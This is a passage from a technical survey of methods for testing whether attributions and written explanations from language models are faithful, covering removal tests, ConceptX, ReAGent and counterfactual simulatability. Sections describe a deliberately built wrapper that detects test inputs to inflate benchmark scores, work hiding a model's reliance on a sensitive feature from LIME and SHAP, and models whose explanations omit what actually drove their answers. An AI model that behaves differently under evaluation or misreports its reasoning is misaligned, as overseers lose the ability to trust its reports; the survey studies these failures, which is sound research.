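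With only 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods on both measures, and more trials, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, so they are not a reliable substitute. ContextCite also led in tests on Mistral-7B and in a smaller evaluation on Llama-3-70B.

Leave-one-out is a useful reference point in these results because no method, including ContextCite, can beat it when k is 1. But leave-one-out needs a separate run for each sentence, and the sampled TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, so ContextCite saves a lot of computation by matching it with 32 runs. For larger k, leave-one-out is no longer guaranteed to be best, because it removes only one sentence at a time and so doesn't measure the effect of removing several together.

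ContextCite's high LDS is less surprising than its top-k results, because the method fits a sum of scores to the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well a sum of scores predicts such effects. Attention weights and semantic similarity are not fitted to removal effects. The result does show that a linear description of how these models use sentences is reasonably accurate, which nobody could have assumed in advance.

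When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, ContextCite's LDS was lower than for sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, as in "not good".

### How the ranking changes on a small budget

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, CAMAB, with SHAP, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not include in their comparisons. ContextCite chooses all its removals at random, whereas CAMAB updates its estimate for every sentence after each query and uses the estimates to choose the next set. Most of its queries therefore test sets that seem likely to preserve the answer.

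Pan and colleagues used 10,000 examples from each of the same three datasets and allowed every method 40 queries to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average drop in log-probability after removing the top-ranked sentence or the top five, with random rankings as a control.

| Dataset | Sentences removed | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
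| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 5 | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

On HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top sentence causes a drop more than 20 times as large as removing a random one. On CNN/Daily Mail, removing its top five causes a drop only about three times as large as removing five random sentences, so the drop of 1.129 is less impressive than it looks. The evidence is also more spread out on CNN/Daily Mail, where a summary draws on several parts of the article. The top sentence accounts for only 35% of the five-sentence drop there, compared with about 73% on HotpotQA.

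ContextCite easily beats the random control but does worse than SHAP in every row. Pan and colleagues suggest that LASSO needs more queries than this to pick out the right sentences. The scoring functions may also contribute, because CAMAB and SHAP fit their scores to the same log-probability that the test measures, while ContextCite fits the converted probability described above. The choice of score can make a large difference for some methods. Nguyen computed gradient-based attributions for the same token's logit (the model's raw output value), log-probability and probability, and the correlations between the resulting rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

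The mismatch cannot explain the whole gap, because the order stays the same under BERTScore. After removal of the top sentence on HotpotQA, similarity to the original answer was 0.509 for CAMAB, 0.562 for SHAP, 0.601 for ContextCite and 0.803 for random rankings, where lower means a bigger change. But methods score well on these tests by finding the most important sentences quickly, which is what CAMAB concentrates on, so its lead on the top-k drop does not establish that it would also predict the effects of random removals better than ContextCite.

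### ConceptX and the test of keeping only the top words

Amara and colleagues (2025) introduced ConceptX, which scores only the words in a prompt that carry meaning. A parser picks out these content words, and the number of links each one has in ConceptNet, a large graph of related words and ideas, is used to measure how rich in meaning it is. Words such as "the" and "of" receive no score and stay in the prompt throughout.

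ConceptX borrows from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins each possible group of the others, with weights that depend on the group's size. In ConceptX, the players are content words, and a group is a set of words left in place. The payoff is how closely the model's resulting response resembles a target text.

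Ten content words form 1,024 possible groups, so ConceptX tries only a sample. It always includes the groups that omit exactly one word, then adds random groups up to a fixed budget. The model writes a response for each group, and an embedding model measures its cosine similarity to the target. The score of word c is

$$\phi(c) = \text{mean similarity with } c - \text{mean similarity without } c.$$

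If responses have an average similarity of 0.82 when "leader" is present and 0.55 when it is absent, ConceptX gives "leader" a score of 0.27. This score is simpler than a true Shapley value because it ignores the weights for group size. When the budget covers only the groups that omit one word, ConceptX ranks the words in the same order as leave-one-out.

Something has to happen to the words outside the group. Sarpong and Commey call the rule that settles this the value function, and consider it often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. ConceptX has three options:

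- It can delete the word, as the older TokenSHAP method does, at the risk of leaving an ungrammatical prompt.
- It can substitute a neutral word from GPT-4o mini, such as "individual" for "leader".
- It can substitute an antonym from ConceptNet, or a random word if there is no antonym.

Neutral replacement keeps the grammar intact, but the replacements are not always neutral. Amara and colleagues instruct GPT-4o mini to avoid synonyms, yet their examples include "silly" for "dumb" and "occurring" for "happening". A word replaced by a near-synonym will seem unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily, because its meaning is still in the prompt.

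By default, the target is the model's original response, so the scores explain what the model wrote. The target can also be a reference text, such as a stereotyped answer written for comparison, or a single aspect, such as "harmful". With an aspect as the target, the scores show which input words push the response towards that quality, even if the original response hardly displays it.

To test faithfulness, Amara and colleagues use a form of sufficiency that they call similarity fidelity. They keep the highest-scored fraction τ of the words in a prompt, replace the others with dots, let the model respond again and compare the new response with the original. For N prompts, the measure is

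$$\text{SimFid}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(f(m^\tau(x_i))),\ E(t_i)\big),$$

where m^τ masks the prompt, f is the model, E is the embedding model and tᵢ is the original response. Higher is better, because the measure records the similarity that survives and not the loss. A prompt half full of dots is also unlike ordinary input, which can affect the response in its own right.

Amara and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini on samples of 1,000 short instructions from the Alpaca dataset, raising τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For all three models, ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, which scores every token. The two performed similarly when the prompt contained less than half of its words, and ConceptX did clearly better when it contained more.

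An attribution is most useful when it identifies a few important words, but ConceptX had no clear advantage when only a few words were restored. Amara and colleagues suspect that it leads at the halfway point because it has restored all the content words by then, while TokenSHAP has used some of its places on words like "the". If so, a method that put the content words first in random order would get much the same benefit. Their random baseline scores all tokens at random, so comparing ConceptX with it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from choosing content words and how much from ranking them well.

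The variants aimed at an aspect or a reference text did about as well as those aimed at the original response, even though the test measures only how well the original response is preserved. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the targets being close in meaning to the responses. The result would also be expected if the choice of units mattered more than the exact scores.

ConceptX and its similarity-fidelity test probably share an embedding model. Amara and colleagues calculate attributions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, use the same symbol for the embedding model when defining the test, and don't name a separate one. They compare all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with a larger model in their gender and steering experiments, but not in the test.

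If the model is the same, the matched scorer gives ConceptX an advantage over the random baseline. It probably gives ConceptX no advantage over TokenSHAP, which also ranks words by the similarity of responses and used the same embedding models, at least in the steering experiments. ConceptX's lead over TokenSHAP therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is its choice of content words.

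When an explanation method and its test share an embedding model, the test can also miss the method's mistakes. Suppose a prompt asks why a treatment is not safe. ConceptX gives no score to "not", so the test replaces it with dots until nearly all the other words have been restored. The model may then explain why the treatment is safe. Embedding similarity can miss this reversal, and the test would then record a success. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptX can overlook negation. Scoring the same responses with an entailment model would show how often overlooked negation changes the result.

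## Why removal tests can mislead and how they have been repaired

Suppose a model changes its answer about Beyoncé's birthplace when an evaluator deletes the sentence that mentions Houston. The evaluator concludes that the sentence influenced the original answer, while other sentences, whose deletion changed nothing, did not. That conclusion needs three premises:

- The output changed because the model lost information, and not because the shortened prompt was unlike anything in its training.
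- The model treats shortened prompts in the same way as ordinary ones.
- If a unit influenced the output, removing it changes the output.

All three can fail. Researchers have found partial repairs, most of them for the first.

### Text unlike anything in training

A prompt with half its words masked is an out-of-distribution input. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does badly on such an input, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unusual text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument is too weak, because a single trained model clearly responded as it did because the evaluator replaced some words.

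Their own objection is that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that the data never covered, the model's response depends largely on other factors, such as the random starting weights and the developer's training settings.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The removal test replaces the word with a special mask token and measures the word's importance against the model's prediction for that token. But the token never appeared in training, so the model never learned what to predict for it. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different starting weights, both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, "good" has an importance of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though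 both copies learned the same thing about the word.

The objection probably has less force when an evaluator deletes whole sentences from a long document, because the remaining text is still grammatical.

Hase and colleagues repair removal tests by also training the model on text with missing tokens. They add a second copy of every training example, with the same label, that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model therefore learns to predict the label from the words that remain. Across six text-classification datasets, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but the models handled masked inputs much better. Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing a token, including deleting it, zeroing its vector and blocking the model's attention to it. Some produced less abnormal inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice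 of removal method.

Only someone who can train the model can use this repair. If an evaluator retrains a copy of a deployed model, the results describe that copy rather than the deployed model.

### Fluent replacements

An evaluator can also leave the model alone and put natural text in place of the removed words, which is the aim of ConceptX's neutral replacements too. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to write the replacements. They first train the editor to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The test then runs as follows:

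1. The model under study classifies a text, such as a film review, and an attribution method ranks its tokens.
2. The evaluator masks the top 10% of the tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the model's second most likely label.
4. If the model's prediction does not flip, the evaluator masks another 10% and tries again, up to a limit of 50%.

The attribution method that needs the least masking on average counts as the most faithful.

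Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and an off-the-shelf one trained to follow instructions. They called an altered text out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows how often this happened on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Each range covers three attribution methods, and the first row also covers three editors.

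| What replaced the top-ranked tokens | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Original text, with attention blocked | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned model may mean that it is bad at recognising damaged text, not that the damage is harmless to it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unnatural text. The rankings of attribution methods are more convincing evidence. With the fine-tuned model, all the replacement techniques produced much the same ranking. With the off-the-shelf model, the three editors still agreed with one another, but the other techniques gave inconsistent rankings.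 Most people who want to explain a text generator are working with an off-the-shelf model, so their choice of replacement may affect how the attribution methods rank.

The attribution methods also did worse on the off-the-shelf model. With the smallest editor on SST-2, a simple gradient method needed to mask 33.5% of the tokens for the fine-tuned model, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking. For the off-the-shelf model, it needed to mask 41.4%, compared with 44.8% for a random ranking. On a dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat random rankings for the off-the-shelf model.

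Fluent replacement can also mislead. The editor is given a target label, so it may write "terrible" into any gap where it fits. The test then measures how easily new words in that position can overturn the prediction, and the original words may have contributed little. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, and a free-form answer has no second label to use as the target.

### Masking tokens in proportion to their scores

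Ordinary removal tests use only the ranking of the tokens. A token in the top 20% disappears completely, whether its score was 0.9 or 0.6. Soft perturbation, which Zhao and Aletras introduced for classifiers in 2023, uses the scores as probabilities. If token i has the vector xᵢ and an attribution score sᵢ between 0 and 1, its altered vector is

$$x'_i = e_i x_i,$$

where eᵢ is randomly 1 or 0. To test sufficiency, the evaluator sets the chance of a 1 to sᵢ, so high-scoring tokens usually survive. To test comprehensiveness, the chance is 1 − sᵢ, so they usually disappear.

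Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the method to text generators. (They mask random entries of each token's vector instead of the whole vector, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its entries.) They found that the probability of one particular next token was too sensitive a measure, because a perturbation often wiped out nearly all of it. They therefore compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

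$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible tokens. If the probabilities of the two words in a vocabulary change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.39.

Finally, they divide by D₀, the distance that results from setting the whole input to zero:

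$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

D_keep is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, and D_remove is the distance when they tend to be removed. Higher is better for both measures. For example, if D₀ is 0.8, D_keep is 0.2 and D_remove is 0.6, both measures equal 0.75.

Zhao and Shan used these measures to test ReAGent, their own attribution method. ReAGent starts with random scores, replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words predicted by another language model, RoBERTa, and records how far the probability of the target word falls. If the probability falls, ReAGent raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. It repeats these steps until the target word stays among the model's top three predictions when RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the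 lowest scores.

The ReAGent paper compared its method with seven others on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. When scores were averaged by task or by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its advantage was largest where the prompt contained one decisive clue, such as "Tennessee" when the model had to produce "Nashville".

Soft perturbation still produces strange inputs. A vector of zeros does not correspond to any word, so a partly zeroed prompt is unlike anything in the model's ordinary training data.

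### Equalising how much text survives

Soft perturbation also introduced a bias toward methods that give every token a high score, because they keep more of the prompt. Huang and Chan (2026) demonstrated this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews from IMDb. Random scores kept 80 tokens on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Established attribution methods kept between 8 and 21 tokens and scored between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat the random scores, keeping 62 tokens and scoring 0.138.

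Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose method A scores three tokens 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, while method B scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The sufficiency test keeps 80% of the tokens on average under A and 40% under B. If only the first token matters, both methods get the same result because the test keeps that token 80% of the time under each, even though A scores all three tokens equally. If the other two tokens help even slightly, A gets the better result.

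Raising A's scores to the power 4.11 turns each 0.8 into 0.4, so both methods now keep 40% of the tokens. A now keeps the decisive token 40% of the time, while B keeps it 80% of the time. The comprehensiveness test improves in the same way, because B now removes the decisive token twice as often as A.

The correction preserves the order of the scores, but it cannot raise a score of exactly zero. That limits its use for methods like ContextCite, which give most units a score of zero.

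Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the resulting curve. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two generation datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should.

No method was clearly best on sufficiency. ReAGent did worse than the other attribution methods, which averaged between 0.487 and 0.505 on one model and between 0.454 and 0.467 on the other. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365, respectively.

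Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but the evidence for its lead is weak. On one model, it scored 0.520 against 0.517 for the runner-up, DeepLIFT. On the other, it scored 0.919 against 0.887, but that lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. (The measure can exceed 1 when partial masking changes the output more than zeroing the whole input does.) Without BoolQ, its average falls to 0.55, slightly below two older methods at 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many network layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model.

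ReAGent's results changed more than any other method's. Its average comprehensiveness was 0.761 and 0.502, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Part of the decline may come from the number of steps, since Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 and Zhao and Shan allowed 1,000 or more. They also used different models. Even so, ReAGent's earlier lead needs a new test with equal retention before anyone relies on it.

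Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order or the model needs more than half of the prompt to do the task. If the model needs that much text, good and bad attributions will look alike at low values of π.

### Scores inflated by a wrapper

Even a perfect attribution score would mean little if the model behaved differently during testing. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They used BERT-based classifiers and took the top 10% of tokens as the explanation.

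Texts reduced to their highlighted words are easy to tell apart from complete texts, as are texts with those words removed. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these three kinds of input and placed it in front of the original classifier. Complete texts pass through to the classifier, so predictions and explanations stay the same. The combined system outputs 100% confidence in the original label when the detector recognises highlighted words on their own, and 0% when it recognises a text without them.

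The table shows comprehensiveness plus sufficiency, with sufficiency defined so that higher is better. The sum cannot exceed 1.

| Attribution method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

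Random highlights with a wrapper scored much higher than LIME without one. The published figures for random highlights are identical on the two datasets, which may be a copying error, but the other rows show the same effect. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, because the original classifier's confidence still averaged 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed from film reviews, which left a lot of room to lower it.

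Nobody is likely to build this wrapper by accident, but the experiment shows that a high score alone does not establish that an explanation is faithful. More worryingly, Slack and colleagues had already exploited this weakness to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, in work that Hsia and colleagues cite.

The simplest defence is for the evaluator to choose a model and compare every attribution method on it, leaving the model unchanged. That doesn't help when a developer submits a model and its explanations together. EVAL-X, a set of measures from Jethani and colleagues, replaces the submitted model with an evaluator model trained on randomly masked text. It is partly meant to catch explanations that encode the answer in which tokens they highlight, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. But Hsia and colleagues found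 simple encoding schemes that still got optimal scores from EVAL-X.

Fluent replacements might make a wrapper harder to build, because its detector would have to recognise edited text that looks normal. Neither Hsia and colleagues nor Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested this.

### Influences that removal hides

A removal test can also miss a real influence when the same information is available elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines both cases by measuring how often the model answers correctly.

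For information elsewhere in the prompt, the study measures accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top-ranked segments and with everything except those segments. It then calculates two ratios:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

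Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context, 80% with the full context, 70% with only the top segment and 78% without that segment. The segment's utility is 0.75 and its removal impact is 0.05. The rest of the context can replace the segment, as with the two sentences that both name Houston, so a removal test alone would make the segment look almost useless.

The same pattern appears in real results for Qwen3-32B, where ContextCite's top segment had a utility of 0.57 and a removal impact of 0.07. Reporting both ratios is a good repair because a large gap between them reveals the redundancy.

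Knowledge in the model's weights is harder to deal with, because an evaluator cannot delete it from the prompt. If the model can answer "Austin" from memory, removing a passage that names Austin barely changes the output, so the passage gets a score near zero.

The study fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents to control what the models knew. It gave them questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning. The overlap between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would have an expected overlap of about 0.33, so at the low end the two rankings were barely more alike than random orderings.

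Fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge of particular documents, and some attribution methods may be unstable anyway. Fine-tuning on unrelated documents would show how much change to expect without any shared knowledge. However, scores from the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability also fell after fine-tuning, as expected if the models needed the passages less.

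The study seems too harsh in treating these changes as a failure of attribution. If a model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly describes the effect of deleting it, but does not show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. The scores also cannot show which source the model used. When the study used them to guess whether each passage's content was already in the model's weights, the best method was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

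An evaluator can at least ask the model the question without any context first. If the model answers correctly, a small removal effect is weak evidence about whether the passage influenced its answer when present.

### Training models on masked contexts

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed to build the conditions for a sound removal test into a model from the start. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires its scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If Δℓ is the observed change in the output's logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores predict, then

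$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \leq \xi,$$

where ξ is the largest acceptable error. Validity requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model met in training.

An attribution can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a model has often seen masked text, so masking is a valid intervention. Two sentences in its prompt name Houston, and masking either one alone lowers the logit by 0.1, so the scores predict that masking both will lower it by 0.2. If masking both lowers it by 3.0, the error is 2.8, and agreement fails for any reasonable ξ. Conversely, scores might perfectly predict the effect of an unfamiliar mask token and still fail on validity, because the effect would depend on a response that the model never learned from data.

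Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tested the idea on the company's own model, Steerling-8B. The model learns to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, rather than to predict the next token. A prompt with a masked word therefore resembles the texts it was trained on. The approach extends Hase and colleagues' extra training of classifiers to the pretraining of a text generator.

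The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also contains a layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison does not measure how much masking alone reduces performance.

Making masked text a valid input answers the objection that it is strange, but doesn't guarantee that a model treats masked and complete texts alike. A model could learn separate behaviour for each, as the wrapper does by design. Masked training may even make some influences harder to detect, because a model that has learned to fill gaps may infer a masked "Texas" from a nearby "Dallas", making "Texas" seem unimportant.

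Developers can also add masked examples when they fine-tune an existing model, but Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees than masking throughout pretraining.

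## Whether a written explanation predicts what the model does

Removal tests work on explanations that point to parts of the prompt. A written explanation is text the model generates, so there is usually no part of the prompt to remove. When a model answers "Austin" to the prompt about Dallas and then explains why, deleting the explanation cannot change the answer, because the answer came first. If the reasoning comes before the answer, deleting it may change the answer. That would show that the model used the text, but not that the text describes what led the model to "Austin".

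Removing words still works as a test when the model itself lists the words that mattered. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) reason in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model that calls certain words important should not be able to make the same prediction without them. But most written explanations are not lists of words, so researchers test what an explanation implies about other prompts. If a model explains that it reached "Austin" by first working out which state Dallas is in, replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" should still give "Austin", and replacing it with "Oakland" should give "Sacramento". Researchers call these changed inputs counterfactuals.

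### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues introduced a simple test of this kind in 2023. The evaluator inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the new word must have contributed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. For example, a model might recommend hiring "an engineer with ten years' experience" but reject "an elderly engineer with ten years' experience", and say the reason is a lack of leadership skills. This explanation fails the test because it leaves out "elderly".

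A model could pass by mentioning every word in the prompt. A correlational version of the test, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore also checks the insertions that made little difference. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied 75 models and simplified the test so that it no longer needs token probabilities. The simplified score is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. If a and b count the answer-changing words that the explanations do and do not mention, and c and d count the same for the harmless words, the score is

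$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. If the explanations mention 12 of those 20 words and 8 of the other 80, φ is 0.5. If they mention 90% of the words in each group, φ is 0, even though they leave out only two of the words that changed the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* objects that this method tests the explanation for the altered prompt, which may be more or less faithful than the explanation for the original prompt. Inserting single words is also a poor way to test explanations that refer to broader concepts, such as a candidate's age.

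### Comparing cited concepts with their effects

The method in *Walk the Talk?* changes whole concepts instead of single words. It has five steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a multiple-choice question and suggests other values for them.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest left alone.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
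4. The evaluator measures how far each change shifts the distribution of answers, and the helper counts how often the explanations cite the concept.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, with 1 as the best result.

The shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the change, the effect is

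$$\sum_y P'(y) \log \frac{P'(y)}{P(y)},$$

averaged over the alternative values of the concept. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Those percentages give gender an effect of 0.42. Not one explanation mentioned gender.

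The main experiments used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

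The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The results for individual concepts are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered "Undetermined". Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on the answer, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Without the wealth information, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. The researchers think that safety training made the model refuse to choose when a social group was mentioned, while its explanations attributed the refusal to ambiguity.

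In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32. The model's explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A correlation is unreliable when a question has only three or four concepts. In the bake-sale question, all three concepts had the same tiny effect on Claude, 0.03, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to get right or wrong. Claude still scored 0.45, probably because the researchers estimate each score partly from the rest of the dataset. The interval for that score ran from −0.18 to 1.00.

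### Contradicting the explanation and comparing attributions

FaithLM (2026) tests an explanation by giving the model a statement that contradicts its stated reason and checking whether the prediction changes. For the Dallas prompt, the statement might be "Dallas is not in Texas". If the model stops answering "Austin", that counts in favour of the explanation.

The test works on any explanation that has a clear opposite, and it doesn't require a list of the concepts in the prompt. But a model may change its answer only because it treats statements in its prompt as true, so denying a fact it never used could have the same effect. Denying an unrelated fact, in a statement of similar length, would show how much of the change comes from this tendency.

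CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed in 2024, calculates SHAP attributions for the model's answer and again for its explanation, then compares the two lists. It needs no edited question or opposing statement. Suppose the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" have scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation. The cosine similarity between the lists is 0.38, which suggests that the answer and the explanation relied on different parts of the prompt.

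CC-SHAP compares which words the answer and the explanation depend on, but it ignores the content of the explanation. A close match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the model had explained, "Dallas is the capital of Texas, so I named its largest suburb," that explanation would also depend heavily on "Dallas".

### Whether an observer can predict the next answer

All these tests need a rule for deciding what an explanation cites or denies. Counterfactual simulatability leaves that judgment to an observer, who reads the explanation and predicts the model's answers to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this method for free-form written explanations.

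In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered "No". The explanation was reasonable as a statement about Morocco, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

For each explanation, a language model writes up to ten related questions. Three human annotators then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. If it does, the question is simulatable. If C is the set of simulatable questions, h(x′) the answer an annotator infers for question x′ and o(x′) the model's actual answer, then

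$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')],$$

where the bold 1 counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions. "Muslims do not eat pork" applies to a narrow set of questions, and "humans do not eat meat" to a wider one, so the second statement is more general. Researchers need both measures because an explanation can be precise merely by applying to almost nothing.

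Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. To check the measure, they made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least detect an explanation that contradicts the model's answer.

### Extending the test to generated text

A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so the yes-or-no version does not apply directly. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead check whether a new output contains what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes", and writes new inputs that the explanation should apply to. A new input is simulatable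 if every unit applies to it. Precision is the share of units that appear in the new output.

They tried this on summaries of news articles and on answers to health questions from a Taiwanese medical website. For the health questions, GPT-4 Turbo also had to separate patient details, which should appear in the new question, from suggestions, which should appear in the new answer. Three students judged the results for each task. The table gives their scores for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations.

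| Task | When the model wrote the explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

On news, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, and on medicine slightly less well. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore used it as the judge in a larger test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine.

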